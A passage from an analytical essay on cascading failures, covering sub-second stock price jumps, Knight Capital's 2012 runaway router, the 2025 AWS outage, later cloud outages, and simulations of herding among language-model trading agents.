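Johnson and colleagues' main claim is that jumps shorter than about one second differ in character from longer ones. They tested whether jump sizes followed a power law, a pattern in which the number of events falls by the same factor each time the size doubles. The fit was very good for jumps longer than a second, but it broke down as they added shorter ones, at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They interpret this as a transition from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

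Their explanation is a model in which N traders watch the same recent price movements and choose among 2^(m+1) strategies, where m is the number of past movements a strategy uses. If there are more strategies than traders, few traders act alike, so their orders largely cancel out and the typical price swing grows roughly with the square root of N. If there are fewer strategies than traders, many traders use the same one by accident, and the swing grows in proportion to N.

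With 1,000 traders and m = 12, there are 8,192 strategies, and the study's formulas give a typical swing of about 30 units. With m = 3, there are only 16 strategies and the swing is at least 144 units. Doubling the number of traders raises the first swing to about 39 units and the second to at least 288. Johnson and colleagues argue that programs that act within milliseconds have to be simple, so fast markets resemble the crowded case, where many traders share few strategies. Programs in such a market would herd without copying one another.

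The evidence for the transition is weaker than the evidence for the jumps. Jumps longer than a second are the rarest, and a test of fit rejects a curve more easily when it has more data, so part of the apparent break could be due to sample size. Johnson and colleagues report that other statistical measures show the same change. But the match with human reaction times does not establish what caused the jumps, because people cannot respond within 100 milliseconds whatever moves the price, even a single careless order.

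Johnson was unsure what the events were, and asked in Quartz's *What if someone told you the stock market crashed* whether they were "lucky breaks for one of the algorithms" or a new form of insider trading. According to Quartz, regulators were not tracking them.

### When one order is enough

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, offer a more mundane explanation. Using the same criterion, they examined 5,140 jumps from September to November 2008 and from May 2010, which is 27.75% of the number Johnson and colleagues counted.

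A US share trades on many exchanges, each with its own list of waiting orders. US rules protect only the best price displayed on each exchange, so a trader can't ignore a better offer at the top of another exchange's list but can ignore the offers below it. With an intermarket sweep order, the sender takes responsibility for matching the best offers elsewhere, and the receiving exchange can fill the rest from its own list without checking the others.

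Suppose exchange A has buy orders for 100 shares at $50.00 and for another 100 at every five-cent step below that. Exchange B has a buy order for 100 shares at $50.00 and one for 5,000 at $49.99. A trader wants to sell 1,200 shares at once. She sends 100 to B, which satisfies the rule, and the other 1,100 to A. Exchange A fills them at eleven successive prices, from $50.00 down to $49.50. The price has ticked down ten times and lost 1%, so this counts as an extreme event, although B still has a buyer for 5,000 shares at $49.99.

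The public record of trades marks those from sweep orders. Golub and colleagues attributed a jump to sweeps if every trade in it had this mark, except any opening trades priced within the best quotes of the previous second. By this test, sweeps started 67.85% of the jumps. In another 4.64%, an exchange had passed part of an ordinary order to its rivals and then filled the rest from its own list. The other 27.51% fitted neither description.

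On 7 October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell by $1.89, or 1.6%, in less than 400 milliseconds and then immediately returned to their previous price. The fall consisted of 58 trades, and the last 57 carried the sweep mark.

If one trader's order works down one exchange's list of waiting orders, no system is reacting to another, so the feedback gain is zero. Many of the 18,520 events may therefore not be cascades. Human reaction time also matters less in such cases, because a sweep order carries a limit, the worst price the sender will accept. Before sending the order, the sender had time to decide how far it could move the price.

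Johnson and colleagues had argued against a regulatory cause because spikes were about as common as crashes, whereas a rule aimed at falling prices would affect only crashes. But sweep orders could still explain both, since a buyer can sweep a list of sell orders as easily as a seller can sweep a list of buy orders.

But the sweep mark does not show why anyone sent the order. A program may have sent it in response to another program's trades, and several programs may have sent sweeps at the same moment. In 38% of the jumps, no trade hit the best quotes on the public data feed, which suggests that traders had cancelled those quotes faster than the feed could report it. Some programs may therefore have been reacting to others. Golub and colleagues infer that high-frequency traders probably caused most of the jumps, because ordinary investors cannot send sweep orders and the jumps are so fast,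 but their data do not identify the traders.

More recently, *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared sub-second price jumps in the US share market across different years and found that liquidity plays a dominant role in how they arise. A shortage of waiting orders would make the price vulnerable both to a single large order and to a chain of reactions.

### Whether fast traders absorb the shock

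Fast traders look more helpful in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018). According to an earlier version of the study, a chapter in Sokolov's *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017), the data cover trading on the Nasdaq exchange in 2008 and 2009 and show whether any of 26 high-frequency firms was on either side of each trade. The study classed the most extreme 0.1% of price changes as extreme movements.

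On average, the fast firms traded against the price movement, buying from other investors as the price fell and selling to them as it rose, even during the largest movements. They did this whether the movement later reversed or proved permanent. Brogaard and colleagues found little evidence that fast firms had caused these movements.

Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) reached a different result for shorter events. They applied the 1.5-second criterion to 74 Nasdaq shares over 2008–2010 and found that high-frequency traders significantly worsened the crashes, while slower traders helped prices hold up. But they call the fast traders' behaviour around these crashes ambiguous.

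The two findings may be compatible. Brogaard and colleagues measured trading in ten-second intervals. A firm that sells in the first second of a fall and buys a larger amount in the next nine would count as a net buyer for the interval, even though its selling had worsened the fall in the first second. The fast traders that Kirilenko and colleagues studied in the E-mini market reversed their trading over a similar interval.

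The fast firms stopped helping when several shares made extreme movements at once, and took more liquidity than they supplied. Sokolov's chapter suggests that the firms built up a lot of risk across many shares at such times, which probably triggered their own risk controls. A firm that would buy one falling share cheaply can reach its risk limits when twenty fall together, and its controls then make it sell. Pauses at share dealers had similarly removed buyers on 6 May 2010.

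### Harm from jumps that reverse within seconds

Most single-share price jumps do little direct harm, mainly moving money from one trader to another. In the Goldman Sachs fall, traders sold 86,000 shares at prices no more than $1.89 below the starting level, so the sellers together lost at most about $163,000 to the buyers.

Other investors who trade just after a jump also pay more. Golub and colleagues found that the gap between the best buying and selling prices averaged 0.24% in the minute before a jump and 0.58% in the minute after. Someone buying $10,000 of shares pays roughly half that gap, so the cost of the trade rose from about $12 to $29. The gap was still wider than usual when the measurements stopped, one minute after the jump. Whatever set off the jump may also have widened the gap, and without a comparison group the study can't show how much of the widening the jump itself caused.

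A price jump can also do damage that a rebound would not undo. When BATS, a US exchange operator, first sold its own shares to the public on 23 March 2012, a series of sweep orders took the price from $15.25 to $0.0002 within 1.5 seconds. BATS withdrew the shares from trading later that day.

The ten shares with the most jumps all belonged to financial institutions. Johnson and colleagues suspected that the jumps were linked to a larger breakdown, and compared them to the tiny cracks in an aircraft's fuselage that precede a break. A simpler explanation is that bank shares moved violently during the financial crisis. The threshold for a jump was fixed at 0.8%, whatever the share's usual movements, so bank shares would have crossed it more often even if the jumps did nothing to weaken the banks.

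Price jumps that happen in many shares at once are a better reason for concern than jumps in single shares. Turiel and Aste (2022), in *Heterogeneous criticality in high frequency finance*, found that large simultaneous crashes are systemic and differ in kind from small ones, which mostly involve thinly traded shares. This fits the change in fast traders' behaviour when several shares move at once. Even a years-long rise in brief single-share jumps could therefore be weak evidence about the risk of a market-wide crash.

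### The eighth server at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its SMARS router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the agency's case against the firm, gives the fullest account of what went wrong with the router. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

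The faulty code was an old function called Power Peg. As exchanges filled the child orders, a counter added up the shares and stopped Power Peg once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, so it no longer stopped Power Peg when the parent order was complete. They did not test whether Power Peg still worked after the change.

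In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new program for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg. To switch it on, they reused Power Peg's old flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. A "yes" now activated the new code on any server that had it.

Starting on 27 July, a technician copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages but missed one, where setting the flag to "yes" still activated the old Power Peg code. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required it.

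From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, as the router processed pre-market orders, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 automatic emails that referred to the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". These were the first warnings, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The market opened at 9:30, so people had almost an hour and a half in which they could have prevented the loss entirely.

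### Forty-five minutes of unwanted trading

After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders continuously because it received no signal that the parent orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system had detected that they were, but did not send this information to the router.

The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders in about 45 minutes. These led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of 74 others, which it had sold without owning. The loss of over $460 million was about 7% of the combined value of these positions.

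When the market opened, senior employees at Knight saw a large volume of positions building up in an internal holding account. But this account collected unmatched trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell which system was responsible. The main monitoring screen did not show the limits Knight had set for each account, gave no automatic alerts, and fell behind when volume was high.

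The holding account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the systems that sent orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over those 45 minutes. At that pace, a limit that could block orders would have done so almost at once, before anyone could react.

Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would also have exposed the fault. A technician who saw 212 orders going in and millions coming out could have traced the problem to the router without understanding Power Peg. The SEC faulted Knight for having no such comparison.

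### Why the repair made matters worse

While the router kept sending orders, Knight's technology team tried to fix it. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working.

The team removed the new code from the seven servers that had received it. Undoing the latest change is a common first response to a software failure, because a fault that appears just after a change usually comes from that change, and the team presumably reasoned this way. But the fault was on the one server that the change had not reached. The other seven still contained Power Peg, which the new code had kept out of use. Customers' orders continued to arrive with the flag set to "yes", and without the new code, the flag activated Power Peg on these servers too.

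The team had spread the failure from one server to seven more. They had misread the system because the flag's meaning depended on which code each server held, and nobody was aware of this. Charles Perrow's idea of complex interaction would predict this kind of mistake.

The team could have tested more safely by disconnecting one server at a time and watching the flow of orders. Each step would have reduced the number of servers sending orders, and the runaway trading would have stopped when they reached the eighth, perhaps within minutes. Instead, they removed the code from all seven healthy servers and left them connected to the market.

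### How far the fault spread

In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of trading volume during the 45 minutes and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of these, it accounted for more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%. Other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

Knight Capital's failure is good evidence that one firm's fault can reach thousands of strangers through a shared market. It is poor evidence about how cascades grow, because the orders came from a server that had lost its instruction to stop and would have kept coming even if no other firm's program had reacted. The growth-time formula does not apply, since the damage grew roughly in proportion to time, with no feedback to multiply it.

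Some other firms' programs may have reacted to the price moves by trading in the same direction, but the SEC's findings do not measure how much this happened. Other traders must have taken the opposite side of Knight's millions of trades, and those who sold to it at inflated prices helped contain the disturbance. The branching ratio among firms that day is unknown, and nothing in the SEC's account suggests that it was near 1.

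The loss could also have caused wider harm more slowly, because it left Knight short of the capital that regulators require. If Knight, which handled a tenth of US share trading, had closed suddenly, its customers would have had to send their orders elsewhere and its trading partners might have gone unpaid. Knight survived, and its parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO, in July 2013.

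### Stopping a system before anyone understands it

Different limits stopped people from acting in each case, and sometimes at different stages of the same one.

| Case | Time available | Limit that bound |
|---|---|---|
| The book about flies | Probably weeks | Detection: nobody was checking the price |
| Selling program, 6 May 2010 | About 13 minutes before the halt | Diagnosis: the whole market was falling |
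| Share dealers deciding whether to resume, 6 May 2010 | Minutes | Knowledge of consequences: exchanges might cancel some trades |
| Sub-second price jumps | Less than 1.5 seconds | Detection |
| Knight before the opening | About 89 minutes | Detection: nobody acted on the emails |
| Knight after the opening | 45 minutes | Diagnosis, then authority and knowledge of consequences |

Knight's staff could have stopped the unwanted trades by disconnecting the router, without knowing the cause. Instead, they spent the 45 minutes looking for an explanation, while the firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

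The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and that its technology personnel needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It is not known whether anyone proposed disconnecting the router and was refused. But a technician without instructions would have had to take responsibility for cutting off a router that carried at least 1% of US share trading, including legitimate customer orders. The harm from disconnecting it was immediate and easy to imagine, while the harm from waiting was harder to see because the monitoring screen lagged.

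This makes the authority to stop a system hard to separate in practice from knowledge of what stopping it will do. People hesitate to use that authority when they cannot tell what will break, and firms hesitate to grant it for the same reason. A firm can settle both matters far more easily beforehand. Knight had a chance to do so in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault but did not consider more broadly how to keep erroneous orders out of the market.

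Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets. The rule requires brokers with that access to have controls that block erroneous orders before they reach an exchange.

Firms that trade with AI agents face the same questions with less experience to draw on. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without first waiting for the model to respond. An agent built this way could stop itself only if the model recognised the problem, so a single model error could both cause bad trades and prevent the halt. Firms that use these designs may add their own controls, which published papers would not show.

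Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, found that only 24 of 75 large US money managers whose regulatory filings disclosed the use of AI reported a formal policy for governing it. In their poll of finance professionals, 88% said they had no working framework for AI agents, but the respondents were volunteers on LinkedIn and may not be typical. Even a written policy would not guarantee a quick stop. Knight had written supervisory procedures for its market access, but none of the reviews under them considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

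## The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers, databases and other computing over the internet, lasted fourteen and a half hours. It began when two copies of an address-updating program interfered with each other in Northern Virginia, but this original fault was gone for more than four fifths of the disruption. Knight's staff could have limited the firm's loss by disconnecting a router, but AWS engineers could not disconnect the failing services because customers depended on them.

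The fullest account is AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, which traces the failure to conventional automation and mentions no AI. Unlike the booksellers' programs, these all belonged to one company, which had authority over every part. Times below are in Pacific time, three hours behind Virginia.

### Addresses, load balancers and health checks

Programs find one another through the domain name system (DNS), a directory that turns names into the numerical addresses of machines. Many AWS services store data in DynamoDB, a database service. To connect to DynamoDB, a program uses DNS to look up the address of the service's entry point, or endpoint. If DNS returns no address, the program can't connect, even if the database is working.

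The addresses lead to load balancers, which spread incoming requests across many servers. Short, automatic health checks repeatedly test whether each machine responds, and if one fails, other programs stop sending it traffic. A service like DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, too many to keep up to date by hand.

### How the database lost its address

AWS used two programs to update DNS. The DNS Planner regularly wrote a plan listing the load balancers for each endpoint and the share of traffic each balancer should receive. The DNS Enactor copied the plan into DNS. Three Enactors ran independently in separate availability zones (isolated groups of data centres) so that updates would continue if one failed.

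Shortly before midnight, two Enactors got in each other's way:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, which was true, and began to update the endpoints. Unusually long delays forced it to retry several of them.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. The second Enactor took one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
4. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main endpoint and wrote its old plan over the newer one. It did not repeat its check.
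5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and every address for the endpoint disappeared with it.

This happened at 11:48 p.m. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so people had to repair it.

Programmers call such a fault a race condition because the result depends on which process finishes first. This one had caused no harm while Enactors finished quickly. AWS ran several Enactors for reliability. Running only one would have prevented the race, but all updates would have stopped whenever that Enactor failed.

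AWS's teams began investigating immediately and identified the DNS problem by 12:38 a.m. By 1:15 a.m., temporary fixes had reconnected some internal services and repaired internal tools engineers needed for the rest of the recovery. The engineers restored all the DNS information by 2:25 a.m. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes, as their computers' stored copies of the faulty record expired.

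### Why new servers would not start

The outage continued after the database recovered, because losing the database had disrupted EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Each virtual server runs on a physical machine that AWS calls a droplet. Customers could not start new virtual servers, though those started before the outage kept running.

A program called DropletWorkflow Manager keeps a lease for every droplet, or physical machine. The lease is a temporary record that the program is managing that machine. The program has to renew it every few minutes through a check that depends on DynamoDB. Between 11:48 p.m. and 2:24 a.m. the checks failed and leases gradually expired. EC2 does not place new virtual servers on a droplet without a lease, so customers received "insufficient capacity" errors even though physical machines were available.

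At 2:25 a.m. the manager began to renew leases across the whole region. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. The manager was working but making no progress, which AWS describes as congestive collapse.

The engineers had no established procedure for this situation and took care not to cause further damage. They tried several measures, then at 4:14 a.m. limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the manager. The restarts emptied the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every droplet had a lease again.

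At Knight, a hasty repair had spread the fault to seven more servers. The AWS engineers had the authority to act but knew little about what each action would do. Their caution avoided a mistake like Knight's but contributed to a delay of almost two hours. It is hard to judge from outside whether an earlier restart would have been safe.

### How health checks removed working capacity

A new virtual server also needs network settings before it can communicate with others. At 5:28 a.m. Network Manager, the program that distributes these settings, began working through the changes that had built up overnight. By 6:21 a.m. it was delivering settings late. Customers could launch servers, but some had no working connection. Engineers reduced the program's load, and delivery times were back to normal by 10:36 a.m.

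The late settings also disrupted AWS's Network Load Balancer. Its health-check system brought new servers into use before their settings had arrived. Some checks then failed even though the load balancers and the machines behind them were healthy. Automation removed the supposedly faulty machines from DNS, then restored them when the next check succeeded.

This switching back and forth put more load on the health-check system and slowed it down. The delayed checks triggered a stronger safeguard, automatic failover, which directs traffic away from an entire availability zone. This took working capacity out of service and left some customers with too little for their traffic.

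Connection errors began at 5:30 a.m., and AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic failover, which returned healthy capacity to service and ended the errors. They turned it on again at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered. If a zone had really failed during those four and a half hours, a person would presumably have had to redirect the traffic.

A replacement rule caused similar trouble at Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service. Redshift automatically replaces servers whose login credentials have expired. Replacing a suspect server is sensible when a spare is ready, but that night there were hardly any spares. The replacements could not start, which left some groups of servers unusable. Engineers stopped the backlog from growing at 6:45 a.m., and replacements began to launch at 2:46 p.m. Staff restored the last affected groups at 4:05 a.m. on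 21 October, 28 hours after DynamoDB lost its address.

Server launches recovered gradually, so AWS gives several times for their recovery. Some launches succeeded from 5:28 a.m., although the engineers' limits still blocked many requests. AWS describes launches as normal at 10:36 a.m. but elsewhere says they began to recover at 12:01 p.m. Engineers began relaxing the limits at 11:23 a.m., and EC2 had fully recovered at 1:50 p.m.

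### Metastable failure

The collapse of the lease manager fits the pattern of a metastable failure, which Bronson and colleagues (2021) described in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, drawing on years of running large computing services. In such a failure, a trigger overloads a system, and a sustaining loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. At AWS, the trigger was the missing database address. The overload then continued because lease attempts timed out and led to more attempts.

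Retries can have the same effect in a much simpler system. Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second, in the order they arrive, and customers send 800 new ones a second. If a customer's program gets no answer within five seconds, it stops waiting and resends the request once. The first copy stays in the queue, and the service still processes it.

The service now stops for ten seconds and then works again at full speed:

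| Seconds since the stoppage began | Requests arriving per second | Requests processed per second | Queue at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 800 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 5–10 | 1,600 | 0 | 12,000 |
| 10–20 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 18,000 |
| 20–70 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 48,000 |

The service restarts with a queue of 12,000 requests. It spends its first seconds on requests that customers have already abandoned, and newer ones expire while they wait, so every request arrives twice. Customers are sending no more new requests than before the stoppage, but the repeats bring the total to 1,600 a second, more than the service can process. A minute after the restart, the service is running at full capacity and no customer has received an answer in time.

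A two-second stoppage would have left a queue of 1,600 requests. Nobody would have waited five seconds, so there would have been no retries, and the spare capacity of 200 requests a second would have cleared the queue in eight seconds. A service that recovers by itself from one stoppage can therefore remain stuck after a slightly longer one.

An operator can break the loop by emptying the queue. Requests sent in the previous five seconds then return as retries, but the queue grows to only about 3,000 requests. That is a three-second wait, so customers again get their answers in time. The restarts at AWS did much the same for the lease manager. Keeping the service under 500 new requests a second would also prevent the loop, because even doubled traffic would stay within capacity. However, the owner would have to leave half the capacity idle.

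The other stages at AWS are less clear examples. Network Manager had a large backlog but may have been clearing it steadily, in which case it needed only time. The health checks did form a loop, since failed checks increased the load that slowed later checks. But the late network settings that started the loop were still arriving when engineers intervened, so nobody can tell whether it would have continued without them.

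Brooker (2021) thought the work by Bronson and colleagues on metastable failures was important but its claim to novelty was overstated, because specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. The examples Bronson and colleagues used were simplified versions of failures at Facebook. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, later searched public incident reports from many other organisations for similar cases.

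Metastable failures are harder to predict than to diagnose, and Bronson and colleagues regarded protection against unknown ones as an unsolved problem. Five months before the outage, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, May 2025) proposed combining mathematical models of queues with simulations and small working imitations of a service to find the conditions under which it could get stuck. The paper demonstrated the method on a simple example. To apply it to an AWS region, which contains many interdependent services, an engineer would have to know which dependencies to include in the model.

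### Fast spread, slow recovery

The first stage of the outage spread about as fast as a flash crash, and no human response could have prevented it. At 11:48 p.m., all new connections to DynamoDB through its public endpoint in Northern Virginia began to fail.

AWS took far longer to recover than the E-mini had in May 2010. The E-mini was back near its earlier price 23 minutes after its low, because a price can recover as soon as enough buyers return. AWS's services had to rebuild leases, distribute network settings and work through queues, and each of these jobs could overload something else.

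| Problem | Began | Action that relieved it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No address for DynamoDB | 11:48 p.m. | Engineers restored the DNS information at 2:25 a.m. | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| Lease manager stuck | 2:25 a.m. | Engineers limited work and began restarts at 4:14 a.m. | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| Load balancers losing capacity | 5:30 a.m. | Engineers switched off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. | 4 hours 6 minutes |

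These delays also gave the engineers time to limit the later damage. If they had realised before 2:25 a.m. how many leases were expiring, they might have restricted the rate of renewal before they brought the database back. Most of the harm in a flash crash has happened by the time anybody understands it, whereas at AWS much of the harm was still to come, and better preparation for recovery could have reduced it.

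Traders lost little when the exchange stopped the E-mini for five seconds, but a pause in a database service directly harms the customers who need it. The AWS engineers therefore slowed or switched off particular pieces of automation and kept the services available as far as they could.

After the outage, AWS disabled the DNS Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the race condition and add protection against wrong plans. It also planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks, and to add new tests of recovery for the lease manager, which had no recovery procedure during the outage.

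### CrowdStrike: a faulty update without a cascade

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on Windows computers, and millions of them crashed. The damage was global and almost simultaneous, but this was a common-cause failure rather than a cascade, because every computer that crashed had received the same file.

Recovery from the CrowdStrike failure was also slow, although no feedback loop sustained it. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update within an hour and a half, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Many computers that had already crashed could not restart normally, so people had to repair them one at a time. Sending the update to a small group first would have limited the damage, because the fault was apparent almost immediately.

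The AWS outage began in a similar way, with many services failing together because they all depended on one database address. It became a cascade when expired leases blocked server launches and a backlog of network settings caused health checks to fail.

### The Microsoft and Google outages of 2026

A year after the AWS outage, failures at Google and Microsoft again disrupted customers who had no part in causing them. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank cited both failures as a reason for financial firms not to rely on a single provider of critical software. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, also warns that AI agents and their interactions are difficult to control. However, the causes that Google and Microsoft have published do not involve AI agents.

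Google's outage on 20 October 2026 began with a power failure at a London data centre, according to the company's incident report, which Neiss (2026) summarises in *Google Cloud*. The data centre normally had two power feeds, A and B, but staff had disconnected B for repairs by opening a circuit breaker. When an underground cable on feed A failed, the backup generators should have started. However, both controllers still detected voltage on feed B, on the far side of the open breaker. Their logic did not account for the breaker's position, so they registered a healthy supply and did not start the generators. The batteries ran out at 7:00 a.m. UK time.

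The second controller gave no protection, because it followed the same faulty logic. Power returned at 8:20, but storage systems did not recover sufficiently from the abrupt shutdown until 11:13. By 13:08, 99.5% of virtual servers were working.

Redirected work also caused some overload in Google's other London zones. Google had been advising affected customers since 10:24 to move their work to another zone or region if they could (*Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region*, 2026). The advice was sensible for any one customer, but many customers moving at once would have added to the load elsewhere. Customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card or withdraw cash for several hours, according to IT Pro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*.

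Microsoft's outage, on 12 November, was much closer to a textbook cascade. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) attributes it to a hidden software defect in the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, its email service. Under heavy load, the defect made a server stop responding. Three ordinary conditions combined to expose it: some servers were out of use for planned maintenance, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. (Microsoft's preliminary account had blamed the missing servers, about 14% of capacity, on an unrelated problem.)

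When servers failed, Microsoft's traffic-management system redirected their connections to the remaining servers, which then failed under the extra load. More than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive in less than two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, though El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* applies the 80% figure to North America alone. If demand stayed constant and spread evenly, each surviving server would have faced about five times its normal load. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure, but a separate fault had disabled them.

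The gateways shared a defect, and the redirected traffic turned it into a cascade. The recovery also showed a sign of metastable failure. According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365障害、ゲートウェイの80%以上が応答不能に 世界規模に拡大した原因とは* (2026), restarted servers failed again because all the waiting connections reached them at once.

Engineers could not fix the outage just by undoing the latest change, because the defect had arrived with an update that began in July. At 19:20 UTC, three hours after the outage began, they established that the problem was the number of unavailable servers, not a surge in traffic. They then had to take servers out of service in groups, restart them, install a correction and restart them again. The main disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that it led hospitals in Britain to cancel some operations.

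Microsoft said the cause was "not related to cyber or AI", and El Cronista reports that the final review also ruled out the use of AI tools. Google's explanation concerns control logic in electrical equipment, and the published accounts of it do not implicate AI agents. According to IBTimes UK, the Microsoft outage did affect AI products, causing errors in the tools that connect OpenAI's and Anthropic's assistants to Microsoft 365.

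## Experiments with AI agents in simulated markets

No one has shown that AI agents caused any of the crashes and outages described so far. Most of what researchers know about how such agents would behave in a market comes from simulations. Much of this work is relevant to whether AI agents would herd more or less than earlier trading programs.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, describes two episodes in which earlier trading programs herded badly. In October 1987, investors held $60–90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance", formulas that sold as prices fell. In August 2007, quantitative funds with similar positions sold them off together. In both cases, separate firms had chosen similar rules. Agents built on language models might make more varied decisions, because each can read the news and reason about its own client. But thousands of them may run on the same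 model and interpret the same news in the same way.

### Why adding agents may not add independent opinions

Suppose N agents each decide how much to buy or sell. Each decision varies around its usual level with variance s², so its standard deviation, the typical size of the variation, is s. The correlation r between two agents' decisions is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average decision is the sum of N individual variances and N(N − 1) covariances of r·s² each, divided by N²:

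variance of the average = s² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first does not depend on N. Adding agents therefore can't push the variance below r·s².

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the average, 10 agents | Same, 1,000 agents | Independent agents that would vary as much as the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% of s | 3% of s | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 38% of s | 23% of s | 20 |
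| 0.2 | 53% of s | 45% of s | 5 |
| 0.5 | 74% of s | 71% of s | 2 |

When 1,000 agents make unrelated mistakes, the mistakes almost cancel out. If the correlation between their mistakes is only 0.2, their average error varies as much as that of five independent agents, and increasing their number to a million would barely reduce that variation.

The formula describes herding at a single moment. It gives the size of the first push on prices, while the feedback gain determines whether that push grows.

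### How alike the models are

Ross and colleagues, in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), directly measured the correlation between the behaviour of seven language models. They gave the models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and underlying value, recent price momentum, volatility and analysts' opinions. Agreement about a share's true value would be harmless, since it brings the price closer to that value, so the study compared the "non-corrective" part of the models' behaviour, which does not move the price towards true value.

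Pairs of more capable models agreed more closely, even after the researchers allowed for pairs from the same provider. This evidence is weaker than the 21 pairs suggest, because each model appears in six of them and one unusual model could affect the result. Ross and colleagues also drew random groups of two to eight models and found that the variance of their average followed the formula. That match was almost guaranteed, because the formula is simple algebra. The size of r is more informative. Kohli reads it as roughly 0.48, which would keep the standard deviation of the average at about 70% of a single model's, however many models take part.

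Agents that use the same provider should agree even more. Kohli cites figures from the web-traffic firm StatCounter in which one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. If 40% of the variation in each agent's views comes from its client's circumstances, the correlation between two agents would be about 0.49. However many clients there were, they would together behave like about two independent investors. Spreading them evenly across countless providers would raise that number only to 3.5. The result is sensitive to the 40% figure, which is an assumption.

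A single firm can have the same problem internally. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a design in which 21 agents each build a portfolio by a different method and another agent acts as chief investment officer. The paper warns that if all of them use one language model, their shared errors could turn the 21 methods into "a single hidden bet". The portfolio calculations are conventional and differ from one another, so the danger arises mainly when the language models judge the results. The paper recommends using several models and adding programs that do not depend on any of them.

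### A simulated run on a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested two kinds of AI investor in a mutual fund game (*Ex Machina*, 2025). Fifty investors hold one share each. Twenty never sell, and the other 30 choose at the same time whether to redeem their share for an immediate payment of 1 or stay in the fund.

To pay out 1, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25, because it has to sell them at a discount. Each redemption therefore costs the investors who remain. If W investors redeem, staying pays

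2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments.

At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 others do, so an investor's best choice depends on what the others do. Redeeming is always better below θ = 0.5, while above about 0.76 (the paper gives 0.77) staying is better even if everyone else redeems. Between these values there are two equilibria, everybody staying and everybody redeeming, in which no investor could do better by acting differently alone. A run in this middle range is a panic, since all the investors would have been better off if everyone had stayed.

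The first kind of agent used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method mentioned earlier, and did not know the payoff formula. Over 500,000 rounds, each agent kept an estimate of what redeeming and staying were worth at each level of θ. After every round, it replaced the relevant estimate with 90% of the old value plus 10% of the payoff it had just received. The agents chose at random at first, then did so less often as training went on. The researchers repeated the training 25 times.

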